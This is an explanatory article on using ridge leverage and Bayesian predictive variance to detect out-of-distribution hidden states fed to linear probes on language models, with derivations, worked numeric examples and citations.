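# Ridge leverage and predictive variance as out-of-distribution detectors for hidden-state activations

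## What is an out-of-distribution hidden state, and why would a regression help to find one?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than the data used to fit a model, so that someone can check or discard the model's output on them. Ridge leverage and predictive variance are two closely related scores for this task when the model is a linear regression and its inputs are hidden states, the vectors of numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. Both scores take little extra computation because they use a matrix that fitting the regression already requires. The algebra behind them is old and proved, but how well they work is less settled because few studies have tested them directly on the hidden states of language models.

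### Hidden states and probes

A language model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then updates the vectors, with each layer replacing every vector with a new one that mixes in information from the surrounding text. The vector for one token at one chosen layer is a hidden state, written h. The model's architecture fixes the length of h, written d, which ranged from 768 to 4,096 across the seven models examined in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026). To represent a whole text as a single vector, researchers usually take the hidden state of the last token or the average over all tokens. Stacking these vectors as rows for n texts gives an n by d matrix, H.

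A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to read a property from h while the network stays fixed. Probing began as a way to test what information hidden states contain, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites work by Alain and Bengio from 2016 among its early examples. Probes now have practical uses too. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly, using only the hidden state at the question's last token, before the model began its answer. Training on 10,000 stored hidden states took under three minutes on an ordinary processor.

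### Ridge regression

When the property is a number y, the simplest probe is a weight vector w whose prediction is w^T h, the weighted sum of the d activations. Ridge regression chooses w to minimise the squared prediction errors on the training data plus a penalty on the size of the weights:

Σ (y_i − w^T h_i)² + λ w^T w

Here λ is a positive constant, the ridge penalty. (Practitioners normally subtract the training means from H and y first, which removes the need for a separate intercept.) Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives (H^T H + λI) w = H^T y, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

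w = (G + λI)^-1 H^T y, with G = H^T H.

The d × d training Gram matrix G is the sum of the outer products h_i h_i^T over all training states.

The penalty keeps the weights from growing large by chance and guarantees that the inverse exists. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook that credits the method to Hoerl and Kennard in 1970, explains that G has no inverse when there are more coordinates than training examples, and nearly lacks one when the coordinates are strongly correlated. Adding λ to the diagonal raises every eigenvalue of G to at least λ. Probes on language models often face this problem. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of probes with a tuned ridge penalty, notes that d is often comparable to the number of labelled examples and sometimes exceeds it.

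In a toy case with d = 2, let the four training states be (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), with labels equal to their first coordinates. Then G is diagonal with entries 10 and 0, so it can't be inverted without a penalty. With λ = 1, the weights are w = (10/11, 0). For a new state (1, 50), the probe predicts about 0.91, the same as for the training state (1, 0). The 50 has no effect because the training data held no information about the second coordinate, so the penalty set its weight to zero. But G still has a 0 on its diagonal for the second coordinate, which shows that no training state had any component in that direction.

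### The problem: a number for every vector

Suppose someone trains a linear probe on short English questions to predict how hard each question is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then a user pastes in a page of computer code. The network turns the code into a vector of the same length d as for the questions, and the probe multiplies it by w and returns, say, 0.73. The probe returns a score because a linear function has a value at every point of the space, including points far from the training data. Nothing in the output distinguishes this 0.73 from the score of a moderately hard question.

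The code example is invented, but Cencerrado and colleagues measured something close to it. They trained their probe on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and tested it on other material. Their yardstick was the AUROC, which here means the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen question that the model gets right above a randomly chosen one that it gets wrong. A coin flip scores 0.5. For Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model they tried, the AUROC was 0.826 on unseen trivia and 0.499 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The probe went on issuing scores for the word problems, and the scores were worthless. GSM8K does not seem to be unpredictable in itself, since probes trained on each dataset did decently on held-out questions from that same dataset. (Their probe used the difference between two class averages, so it was linear but not a ridge regression.)

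Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan used linear regression among other probes. They predicted language learners' proficiency levels from the hidden states of 6,049 essays in nine collections, then refitted the probes with one whole collection left out and tested them on that collection. Average agreement with the human ratings (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) fell from 0.587 to 0.379 across all probes. For linear regression on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, averaged over layers, it fell from 0.531 to 0.248.

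In the 4-billion-parameter version, they found that the linear probe occasionally predicted levels outside the rating scale even on familiar collections, and did so far more often on unfamiliar ones. A simple range check could catch those predictions, but it would miss the wrong predictions that fall within the scale. The authors' warning about "confident but misleading" assessments of learners concerns these in-range errors. Catching them requires examining h itself, because the predicted level alone doesn't show that anything is wrong.

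### Out of which distribution?

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the data used to fit the probe, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. An "OOD hidden state" is the hidden state of an OOD input. The label describes where the input came from, which may not be identifiable from a single hidden state h, because two quite different texts can in principle produce nearly the same h.

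This definition is a little broader than the usual one. Lu, Wang and colleagues' 2024 survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which mostly covers classifiers, defines OOD samples as those that belong to none of the training categories. A regression has no categories, so OOD has to be defined relative to the distribution of the fitting data as a whole.

A hidden state is OOD relative to the examples used to fit the probe, not the data used to pretrain the network. Pretraining data tends to be vast, and outsiders often do not know what it contains, but it very likely includes code. The network may well complete the page of code in the example fluently, even though the page is OOD for a probe fitted only on English questions. Lu and colleagues use the term PT-OOD for OOD samples that overlap with the pretraining data, and report that detecting them becomes much harder when the network's features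 do not separate them linearly. Most of what a probe on a large language model would need to flag is presumably PT-OOD.

A prediction on an OOD hidden state can still be correct. The trivia probe on Llama 3.3 70B reached an AUROC of 0.880 on questions asking which country a city is in, which is higher than its AUROC on trivia. A perfect OOD detector would have flagged all of those questions, and a user who threw out the flagged predictions would have lost some of the best ones. A flag means that the probe's performance on its own data is no longer a reason to trust the prediction.

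### Near and far

Far-OOD inputs are very unlike the fitting data, such as code when the fitting data is trivia questions, while near-OOD inputs differ only modestly, such as longer questions or questions from a school exam. There is no agreed boundary between the two. Lu and colleagues define the split in one place by how far the inputs have shifted and in another by how hard the OOD data is to detect, so it is partly circular to conclude that near-OOD detection is harder.

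For probes on language models, the distinction is related to how well a probe transfers. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), probes transferred reasonably well to a new dataset within the same domain, such as a new set of factual questions, but not consistently to a new domain, such as from facts to mathematics. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) measures transfer within mathematics. A probe on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained to predict success on the MATH dataset, had an AUROC of 0.841 on MATH, 0.730 on GSM8K and 0.654 on problems from AIME, a competition for strong school students. Most of the drop occurred because success is harder to predict on GSM8K and AIME, where even probes trained directly on each dataset reached only 0.758 and 0.712. The shift itself lowered the AUROC by between 0.03 and 0.06.

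A shift can also come from the input's format, even when the topic stays the same. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

The most useful part of a hidden state to examine may also depend on the size of the shift. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) splits a classifier's activations into a component that strongly affects its output and one that barely does. The component with little effect exposed far-OOD inputs better than the raw activations did. For near-OOD inputs, the tested detection methods worked better when they used only the influential component. These networks were classifiers with a trained output layer, so the finding does not transfer directly to a probe on a language model, but it suggests that a detector that treats all directions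 alike may suit one kind of shift better than the other.

### How to score a detector

An OOD detector assigns each hidden state a score, and here a higher score means a more suspicious state. To test the detector, researchers collect scores for inputs known to be in-distribution and inputs known to be OOD. The AUROC is now the probability that a random OOD input scores above a random in-distribution one. Suppose five in-distribution states score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and four OOD states score 4, 6, 7 and 9. The OOD state has the higher score in 16 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80.

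AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a detector in use has just one, so FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold. In Lu and colleagues' convention, the threshold is set so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts. Other authors set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, and then count the share of in-distribution inputs that it wrongly flags. Lower is better either way, but the two figures can differ so much that an FPR95 means little unless its convention is stated. For example, if a detector scores 90% of OOD inputs above every in-distribution input and the remaining 10% below every one, its AUROC is 0.90. Its FPR95 is 10% in Lu and colleagues' convention but 100% in the other, because the threshold has to drop below all the in-distribution scores before the detector catches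 95% of the OOD inputs.

People who deploy a detector usually have no OOD examples, so they choose a tolerable false-alarm rate and set the threshold from in-distribution data alone. For a 5% rate, the threshold is the score that 5% of held-out in-distribution states exceed. The fraction of flags that are correct then depends on how common OOD inputs are. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector catches 70% of those, it raises 70 correct flags and 495 false ones, so about one flag in eight is correct. If half the inputs were OOD, more than nine in ten flags would be correct with the same detector and threshold.

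### What the regression leaves behind

Computing the ridge weights required building G and inverting G + λI, or an equivalent calculation. G depends on the training states but not on the labels, and it summarises how far those states extend, in total, along every direction of the space. In the toy case, its diagonal was enough to show that (1, 50) lay outside the data. Nobody can check this by eye with thousands of correlated coordinates, but the formula h^T (G + λI)^-1 h provides a check for any new state h. Statisticians call this quantity the ridge leverage, and *On Fast Leverage Score Sampling and Optimal Learning* (2018) formally defines it for points outside the training set. For d = 4,096, it takes about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than the billions that a network with 8 billion parameters performs for a single token.

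Least-squares probes save the most computation because fitting them already requires G. Fitting a logistic probe, as Gao and colleagues do, or a difference of averages, as Cencerrado and colleagues do, doesn't require G, so it has to be computed separately. That takes only one pass over the stored hidden states and no labels, and the same G can be used for every probe trained on those states.

Cencerrado and colleagues found that as few as 160 training examples gave robust performance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 160 examples leave at least 3,936 independent directions in which no training state has any component. The hidden state for a new question from the same source will almost certainly have a component in some of these directions, so novelty alone doesn't show that a state is out of distribution. A useful check must compare the state's novelty with that of held-out states from the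 familiar source.

The alternative is to fit a second model, a density model, which estimates how probable a hidden state is under the fitting data without a regression target. Lu and colleagues class such probability-based methods as a separate family, and one example in their survey describes each known category with mixtures of Gaussian distributions. Such a model needs its own fitting and tuning, but it can represent several separate clusters with empty space between them, which G cannot do because it is a single sum over all training states.

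## How does ridge leverage flag an unfamiliar hidden state?

Ridge leverage modifies ordinary leverage, a score that statisticians have used since at least the 1970s to find unusual examples in regression data. Ordinary leverage works with a handful of input variables, but it needs the inverse of G, which often doesn't exist for hidden states. Ridge leverage adds λ to the diagonal of G to make it invertible, and the size of λ determines how heavily the score counts directions that the training data never covered.

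### Ordinary leverage

A least-squares regression without a penalty has weights w = G^-1 H^T y, so its fitted values, the predictions for its own n training examples, are

ŷ = Hw = Py, with P = H G^-1 H^T.

Statisticians call P the hat matrix because it turns y into ŷ, pronounced "y-hat". *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA* (Hoaglin and Welsch, 1978) credits the name to John Tukey.

The leverage of training example i is the i-th diagonal entry of P, which equals h_i^T G^-1 h_i. It measures how far the fitted value for that example moves when its label rises by 1 and the other labels stay fixed. The regression reproduces the example's label exactly, whatever the label is, if the leverage is 1, while the other examples almost entirely determine the fitted value if it is near 0. Leverage depends only on where the examples lie, since the formula doesn't involve the labels. An example has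 high leverage when the others do little to constrain the fit at its position.

Applying P twice is the same as applying it once (P² = P). Each leverage therefore equals its own square plus the squares of the other entries in its row, so it must lie between 0 and 1. The leverages add up to p, the number of columns in the data, so their average is p/n. Hoaglin and Welsch suggested examining any example with leverage above 2p/n. They based this rule on experience, not proof, and other guides differ. For example, the CBU statistics Wiki's *Checking for outliers in regression* suggests three times the average for samples under 30.

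Hoaglin and Welsch illustrated the rule with ten wooden beams, predicting each beam's strength from a constant, its specific gravity and its moisture content. With three columns and ten beams, the cut-off is 2 × 3/10 = 0.6. Beam 4 just exceeds it with a leverage of 0.604, although neither its specific gravity (0.441) nor its moisture content (8.9) is the most extreme in the set. The combination is unusual because all the other light beams are much moister. A scatter plot shows this when there are two variables, but with more, an example can be far from the rest without standing out in any plot of one or two variables.

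### Testing new inputs for extrapolation

The formula h^T G^-1 h also works for a vector from outside the training data. Dalhousie University's lecture notes *Leverage* call a new point a "hidden extrapolation" if its leverage exceeds the largest in the training data. The extrapolation is hidden because each variable can still be within its usual range. For example, a new beam with a specific gravity of 0.41 and a moisture content of 8.8 is within the range of the original ten beams on both variables, but its leverage is 0.96.

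The commercial statistics package JMP offers the same test. It can flag a prediction whose leverage exceeds either the largest training leverage or three times the average, and users can adjust both multipliers (*Statistical Details for Extrapolation Control Metrics*, 2025). The new beam's leverage exceeds both thresholds, which are 0.604 and 0.9 respectively.

Chemists also use a cut-off of three times the average leverage to decide whether a model's calibration data cover a new compound. *Applicability Domain of Polyparameter Linear Free Energy Relationship Models* examines this practice for regressions with six fitted parameters. In repeated simulations with experimental data, prediction error rose with leverage, as it must for leverage to work as a detector. But models calibrated on a large set, such as 100 compounds, were so robust to extrapolation that the usual cut-off may be too strict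 for them.

Low leverage doesn't guarantee a good prediction. In *Diagnosing the Information Limits of In Vitro Drug Release*, 297 of 300 drug formulations had leverage below the cut-off of three times the average for two of the prediction targets, yet predictive performance remained limited. The paper attributes this to missing details of manufacturing and microstructure in the 15 input features, and to differences in conditions between studies. Leverage can't detect a missing variable because it measures a point's position using only the variables that are included.

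All these regressions have between 3 and 15 columns. With 4,096 columns, the old cut-offs no longer work. For 10,000 training states, the average leverage is 0.41 and three times the average is 1.23, which no training state can reach. For 160 training states, G has no inverse. We can still define P as a projection, but if no training state is a weighted sum of the others, the regression can fit any set of labels exactly. P is then the identity matrix, and every training state has a leverage of 1.

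### Adding the penalty

Ridge leverage replaces G^-1 with (G + λI)^-1:

ℓ(h) = h^T (G + λI)^-1 h

For any λ above 0, every vector has a score. Where G does have an inverse, setting λ = 0 gives ordinary leverage again.

When G has no inverse, its pseudo-inverse can replace it, but this is unsuitable for scoring new states. The pseudo-inverse inverts G in the directions that the training states cover and returns zero in the rest. A new state that lay entirely in the uncovered directions would therefore score 0, the lowest possible value, even though a detector should flag it first. *Fast Low-Rank Tensor Decomposition by Ridge Leverage Score Sampling* (2021) uses a pseudo-inverse in its definition of ridge leverage, which also covers the case λ = 0. This is harmless there because the paper scores only rows of the training matrix, which have no component in the uncovered directions.

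Another option is to compute leverage from only the k directions along which the data extend furthest. *Input Sparsity Time Low-Rank Approximation via Ridge Leverage Score Sampling* (2015) rejects such scores because the best k directions are not always unique and small changes to the data can alter them. The ridge penalty avoids this problem by reducing the influence of weak directions gradually.

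The paper aimed to approximate large matrices, and much of the work on ridge leverage has similar aims. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) credits Alaoui and Mahoney with first proposing the scores, which they used to choose a small sample of data points that could stand in for the whole set. Musco and Musco (2016), in *Recursive Sampling for the Nyström Method*, explain why this helps when a dataset has one large cluster and several small ones. Uniform sampling can miss a small cluster, whereas sampling in proportion to ridge leverage favours points that the others can't easily replace. The accuracy guarantees in this literature apply to sampling and don't cover how well the score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, although the algebra behind the score holds for any h.

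### The score, direction by direction

An eigenvector of G is a unit vector u_j that multiplication by G scales without turning, and its eigenvalue g_j is the scaling factor. Because G = H^T H, g_j equals the sum of (u_j^T h_i)² over all training states, which is their total squared extent along u_j.

The d eigenvectors are at right angles to one another, so G = Σ g_j u_j u_j^T and I = Σ u_j u_j^T. Adding λI therefore raises each eigenvalue from g_j to g_j + λ, and inverting the matrix replaces each eigenvalue with its reciprocal. Multiplying by h on both sides then gives

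ℓ(h) = Σ_j (u_j^T h)² / (g_j + λ).

Each term is the squared component of h along one direction u_j, divided by the sum of λ and the training data's total squared component along u_j. If the training data have no component along u_j, the term is (u_j^T h)² / λ, which is large when λ is small.

Take four training states in three dimensions: (3, 1, 0), (3, −1, 0), (−3, 1, 0) and (−3, −1, 0). They extend far along the first coordinate, a little along the second and not at all along the third. G is diagonal with entries 36, 4 and 0, so its eigenvectors are the coordinate axes. Now let three new states arrive, one on each axis: a = (6, 0, 0), b = (0, 3, 0) and c = (0, 0, 2). With λ = 1, their scores are

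ℓ(a) = 36/(36 + 1) = 0.97
ℓ(b) = 9/(4 + 1) = 1.8
ℓ(c) = 4/(0 + 1) = 4.

The longest state, a, has the lowest score because the training data cover the first axis well, even though a extends twice as far along it as any training state. The shortest state, c, has the highest score because no training state has a component in its direction.

This ordering depends on λ:

| λ | Each training state | a | b | c |
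|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.24 | 400 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.97 | 1.80 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

At λ = 100 the order reverses. The three denominators are now 136, 104 and 100, which are so similar that the score is roughly the squared length of the state divided by λ and depends little on the training data. State c scores below the training states, so a detector would treat it as more familiar than the data used to fit the probe.

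A very small penalty causes the opposite problem. At λ = 0.01, a component of 0.1 along the third axis adds 1 to the score, twice the total score of a training state, so slight noise in an empty direction could trigger a flag. A suitable λ has to be chosen by testing on held-out states. It also depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation in the example were ten times as large, the entries of G would be 100 times as large, and λ = 100 would give the scores that λ = 1 gives here.

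A low score doesn't show that any training state is nearby. The origin scores 0 at every λ, even though no training state is near it, and states close enough to the origin also score low. The state (0.3, 0.1, 0) is a tenth as long as the training state (3, 1, 0) and has a hundredth of its score. This makes sense for a linear probe, because if the relationship is linear, weights that give the right value at (3, 1, 0) also give the right value at a tenth of that vector. Including an intercept moves the minimum to the training mean, where ordinary leverage is 1/n instead of 0, as the notes from Dalhousie University show. In the example, the training mean is already the origin.

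### Why a high score means extrapolation

So far the score may look like a measure of oddity that happens to share a matrix with the regression. Pauwels, Bach and Vert (2018), in *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions*, derive a formula that ties it more closely to prediction. They work with general classes of functions, but for a linear probe the formula reduces to

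1/ℓ(h) = the minimum of Σ_i (v^T h_i)² + λ v^T v, over all vectors v with v^T h = 1.

We can read v as a change to the probe's weights that shifts the prediction at h by 1. The first term measures how much this change shifts the predictions for the training states, and the second is the usual penalty on its size. If some change shifts the prediction at h while barely affecting the training predictions, the minimum is small and the score is high.

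For c, such a change is v = (0, 0, 1/2). It shifts the prediction at c by 1 and leaves all four training predictions unchanged, so the total is just the penalty of 1/4, and ℓ(c) = 1/(1/4) = 4. For a, the change with the smallest total is (1/6, 0, 0), which moves every training prediction by half a unit. The squared changes and the penalty add up to 4 × 1/4 + 1/36 = 1.03, so ℓ(a) = 1/1.03 = 0.97. The training labels provide evidence against a wrong prediction at a, because the weights that produce it would also fit the training data worse, but they provide no such evidence at c.

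Musco and Musco give another formula, which they state for training points but which holds for any h:

ℓ(h) = the minimum of ‖h − H^T α‖² / λ + ‖α‖², over all vectors α of n weights.

Here H^T α is a weighted sum of the training states, and the score is low when a sum with small weights comes close to h. Weights of 0.5 and −0.5 on the four training states rebuild a exactly, with a penalty of 4 × 0.25 = 1. Slightly smaller weights leave a small error but reduce the total penalty to 0.97. Rebuilding b exactly takes weights of ±0.75, with a penalty of 2.25, and allowing some error reduces the total to 1.8. No weighted sum has any component along c, so the total is lowest when all the weights are zero, and the penalty for the remaining error is ‖c‖²/λ = 4.

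The probe's prediction at h is Σ α_i y_i, so the weights in the best α are also the probe's weights on its training labels. (*Fast Low-Rank Tensor Decomposition by Ridge Leverage Score Sampling* defines these weights for pairs of training rows, under the name cross ridge leverage.) For c the weights are all zero, so the probe predicts 0 whatever the training labels were, and that prediction comes entirely from the penalty.

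### When there are fewer states than dimensions

The best α has an explicit solution. Let K = HH^T be the n by n matrix of inner products between training states, and let k = Hh be the list of inner products between those states and the new one. Then α = (K + λI)^-1 k, and substituting it into the formula gives

ℓ(h) = (‖h‖² − k^T (K + λI)^-1 k) / λ.

This gives exactly the same score with an n by n inverse instead of a d by d one. With 160 training states in 4,096 dimensions, the inverse has 25,600 entries instead of 16.8 million. Scoring a state takes about 0.7 million multiplications, most of them to compute k, instead of 17 million.

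For state a, k is (18, 18, −18, −18), and the formula gives 36 − 35.03 = 0.97, as before. When λ is very small, the computer subtracts two nearly equal numbers and divides the difference by λ, which magnifies any rounding error.

### What training states score, and what new ones score

A training state always scores below 1. Giving that state a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0 reconstructs it with a penalty of 1, and slightly reducing its weight always lowers the penalty. Each training state in the example scores 9/37 + 1/5 = 0.44.

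Adding up the ridge leverages of all n training states gives the effective dimension:

d_eff = Σ_i ℓ(h_i) = Σ_j g_j / (g_j + λ)

The second equality comes from summing the spectral formula over the training states, because the squared components along u_j add up to g_j. A direction adds nearly 1 to the total if its eigenvalue is much larger than λ, and nearly 0 if it is much smaller. In the example, the effective dimension is 36/37 + 4/5 + 0 = 1.77. *Make the most of what you have* notes that the effective dimension equals the rank of the data at λ = 0 and shrinks to zero as λ grows. The example data has rank 2, and its effective dimension falls to 0.30 at λ = 100.

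The average training score is therefore d_eff/n instead of p/n, and one could adapt the old cut-offs by replacing p with d_eff. With λ = 1, twice the average is 0.89, which flags all three new states. Three times the average is 1.33, which doesn't flag state a. But Hoaglin and Welsch based their rule on experience with ordinary regressions, which doesn't establish that either multiple suits hidden states.

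A new state's score can exceed 1. Its maximum is ‖h‖²/λ, reached when h is at right angles to every training state, as c is. *Leverage and Influence*, a tutorial that extends ridge leverage to the activations in a network's penultimate layer, describes the score as bounded by 1/λ, but its derivation gives ‖h‖²/λ. The two bounds are equal only when h has length 1. State c has length 2, so at λ = 1 it scores 4, which exceeds the tutorial's stated bound of 1.

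Even an ordinary new state tends to score higher than the training states, because each training state contributed its own outer product to G, which lowers that state's score. A fair comparison uses the score each training state would have had if it had been left out of G.

Nobody has to refit anything to find that score. Write A = G + λI. Removing the training state h from the data changes A to A − hh^T, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of the new matrix:

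(A − hh^T)^-1 = A^-1 + A^-1 h h^T A^-1 / (1 − ℓ)

Hoaglin and Welsch use the version without a penalty to study what happens when an analyst deletes a data point. Multiplying by h on both sides turns the right-hand side into ℓ + ℓ²/(1 − ℓ), which simplifies to

leave-one-out score = ℓ / (1 − ℓ).

In the example, 0.44 becomes 0.80. Dropping (3, 1, 0) and rebuilding G from the other three states gives the same answer, 82/103. (If the analyst subtracts the training mean first, the identity ignores the small shift in the mean that removing a state causes.)

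The correction is larger when the training states cover the space more thinly. A leverage of 0.02 barely changes, rising to 0.0204. With 10,000 training states in 4,096 dimensions and a negligible penalty, the average leverage rises from 0.41 to 0.69. With 160 states and a small penalty, training leverages could easily be around 0.99, which the correction raises to 99. JMP's option of flagging anything above the largest training leverage would then flag nearly every new input, including those from the familiar source.

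The correction removes only one state at a time, so it doesn't expose groups of similar outliers in the training data. The Dalhousie notes show that if r training examples have identical inputs, each has an ordinary leverage of at most 1/r. The same limit holds with a penalty. If four copies of c had been in the training data, the third diagonal entry of G would be 16 instead of 0, and a new state equal to c would score 4/17 = 0.24, well below the 0.44 of the original training states. Similarly, a few pages of code in a collection of English questions could make later pages of similar code look familiar, even if the probe had learned very little about them.

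## How is leverage related to the predictive variance of Bayesian linear regression?

Ridge regression returns one set of weights, so it gives no error bars for its predictions. Bayesian linear regression treats the weights as uncertain and, for each input, returns a distribution of predictions whose variance is called the predictive variance. For a linear probe, the predictive variance equals the labels' noise variance times (1 + ridge leverage), so the two scores flag the same hidden states. This equality fails when the noise differs between inputs, and classification probes need a modified version.

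### From a prior to an error bar

Bayesian linear regression assumes that each label is a weighted sum of the activations plus noise, y = w^T h + ε, where ε is normal with mean 0 and variance σ². The prior on the weights is N(0, τ²I), which means the weights are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance τ².

Bayes' rule multiplies this prior by the probability of the training labels given w. Taking the logarithm, reversing its sign and dropping the terms without w leaves

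(1/2σ²) Σ (y_i − w^T h_i)² + (1/2τ²) w^T w.

Multiplying this by 2σ² gives the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ². The ridge weights are therefore the most probable weights, as the textbook chapter *Regression* notes. The penalty is stronger when the labels are noisier or the prior is narrower.

The same expression gives the spread of the weights. Its quadratic part is ½ w^T (G/σ² + I/τ²) w. A Gaussian with covariance S has ½ w^T S^-1 w in that place, so the distribution of w given the data, the posterior, is Gaussian with

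S^-1 = G/σ² + I/τ² = (G + λI)/σ², and therefore S = σ²(G + λI)^-1.

The prediction w^T h then has variance h^T S h = σ² ℓ(h). This is the epistemic variance, the part that comes from uncertain weights. A new label also contains its own independent noise, which adds σ²:

predictive variance = σ² + σ² ℓ(h) = σ²(1 + ℓ(h)).

Because σ² is the same for every input, both scores rank any set of inputs in the same order. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on that order, so they are the same for both scores. A threshold of t on the leverage corresponds to a threshold of σ²(1 + t) on the variance. The scores differ in their units, so changing the labels from a 0–1 scale to a 0–100 scale multiplies the predictive variance by 10,000 but does not change the leverage.

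This example uses the four training states from the previous section, (±3, ±1, 0), with σ² = τ² = 0.25, so λ = 1. The prior variance in the table, τ²‖h‖², is the variance of the prediction before the regression has any training data.

| New state | Leverage | Prior variance | Epistemic variance | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = (6, 0, 0) | 0.97 | 9.00 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| b = (0, 3, 0) | 1.80 | 2.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
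| c = (0, 0, 2) | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

The training data removed 97% of the prior variance at a, 80% at b and none at c. The point c kept all of its variance because of a general rule that Williams, Qazaz and colleagues noted in *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density* (1995). A test point keeps its full prior variance if its prediction has no prior correlation with the predictions at any training point. The n by n formula for leverage, multiplied by σ², can be read the same way, as the prior variance τ²‖h‖² minus the variance that the training states removed.

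The prior N(0, τ²I) is mostly a convenience. With a general prior covariance P, the term λI becomes σ²P^-1, and plain ridge leverage no longer matches the predictive variance. Williams and colleagues warn that the simple prior isn't sensible in general, because its implications for the predictions depend on the choice of features. For hidden states, it implies that uncertainty before any data are seen is proportional to the hidden state's squared length, so a few very large activations can dominate it.

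### Error bars without a prior

Leverage also appears in error bars that involve no prior. In *Generalized Leverage Score for Scalable Assessment of Privacy Vulnerability*, Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026) study attacks that try to determine whether an example was in a model's training set. For least squares without a penalty, they prove that the residual (the label minus the prediction) has variance σ²(1 − ℓ) for a training example and σ²(1 + ℓ) for a fresh label at the same input, where ℓ is the ordinary leverage. The variance is lower for the training example because the fit has already moved towards the noise in its label, and higher for the fresh label because its noise is independent of the errors in the fitted weights.

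With a penalty, this agreement breaks down. Suppose the true weights are fixed and only the noise in the training labels varies from one imaginary repetition to the next. The variance of the ridge prediction across repetitions is then

σ² h^T (G + λI)^-1 G (G + λI)^-1 h,

which has an extra factor of G in the middle. For c it equals 0. The probe predicts 0 at c in every repetition, so a score based on this variance would rank c as the safest of all inputs.

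The Bayesian variance also includes the error caused by the penalty shrinking the weights towards zero. Averaged over the prior, the square of that error is σ²λ h^T (G + λI)^-2 h, and adding it to the variance across repetitions gives exactly σ² ℓ(h). In units of σ², the variance across repetitions and the squared error are 0.95 and 0.03 for a, 1.44 and 0.36 for b, and 0 and 4 for c. A common shortcut is to refit a ridge probe on many random resamples of the training data and treat disagreement between the refitted probes as uncertainty. This also misses the shrinkage error at c, because no resample contains a state with a component along the third axis, so all the refitted probes make the same prediction there.

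### How the labels enter

The posterior covariance σ²(G + λI)^-1 does not contain the labels y, so they have no effect on the error bars once σ² and λ are fixed. Williams and colleagues state this for any regression that is linear in its weights, and prove that adding a training point never raises the variance at any input. If two annotators label the same text 0 and 10, adding both examples lowers the epistemic variance around that text by exactly as much as two matching labels would. The disagreement can affect the error bars only by raising the estimate of σ², which widens them by the same factor for every input.

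The average squared residual on the training data underestimates σ² because of the factor 1 − ℓ. With 10,000 training states in 4,096 dimensions and no penalty, the average leverage is 0.41, so the average squared residual is about 0.59σ² on the training states. On new states from the same source, it is about 1.69σ² if the training leverages are all close to their average. Using the training residuals to estimate σ² would therefore make the error bars much too narrow, though it would not affect a detector that uses only the ranking.

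The labels can also alter the ranking if they determine λ. In *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer*, Fiedler and Lucia (2023) choose σ² and τ² by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels after averaging over all weights. Under the model, the labels are jointly Gaussian with covariance σ²I + τ²HH^T. If they have no linear relation to the hidden states, this tends to push τ² towards 0, so λ becomes very large. In the previous section, a very large λ moved c from the top of the ranking to the bottom. A probe for an unpredictable property could therefore have a much worse detector than a good probe on the same states, purely because of how the analyst set λ.

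Regressions with the same training states and the same λ give each input the same leverage. For example, suppose one probe predicts a question's difficulty and another predicts the language of the text, and both are fitted on the same English and French questions with the same λ. A page of computer code then has the same leverage under both. The language probe might still work on the comments in the code while the difficulty probe's predictions are meaningless, but you can't tell from the leverage which probe is failing. Their predictive variances differ only by a constant factor, the ratio of their noise variances.

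Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, took this to an extreme by fitting Bayesian regressions that predict every activation in one layer from the activations in the layer before. Their aim was to detect wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, not OOD inputs. They got around the shared score in two ways. They estimated the penalty separately for each activation, and they also used the target values. A network computes its next layer anyway, so the true target is available for every new input, and one can check how improbable it was:

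−log p(y | h) = ½ log(2πs²) + (y − w^T h)²/(2s²), with s² = σ²(1 + ℓ(h)).

The squared error in the second term is specific to each regression. An ordinary probe has no such check, because the reason for using it is that nobody knows y. (Anyone copying the formulas from Dakhmouche and colleagues should note that their general expression for the posterior covariance has σ² where the prior variance τ² belongs. Taken literally, it would fix λ at 1 for every dataset.)

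### Noise that changes with the input

Some labels are noisier than others. Two teachers may agree on the level of a very simple essay and disagree about an ambitious one full of mistakes. If the label of training state h_i has noise variance σ_i², the derivation goes through with

S^-1 = Σ h_i h_i^T / σ_i² + I/τ²,

and the predictive variance at a new state is σ²(h) + h^T S h, where σ²(h) is the noise variance there. Fiedler and Lucia give the same matrix for a general noise covariance. The equivalence with leverage has now failed in two places. Training states with noisy labels count for less in the matrix, and the added noise term is no longer a constant.

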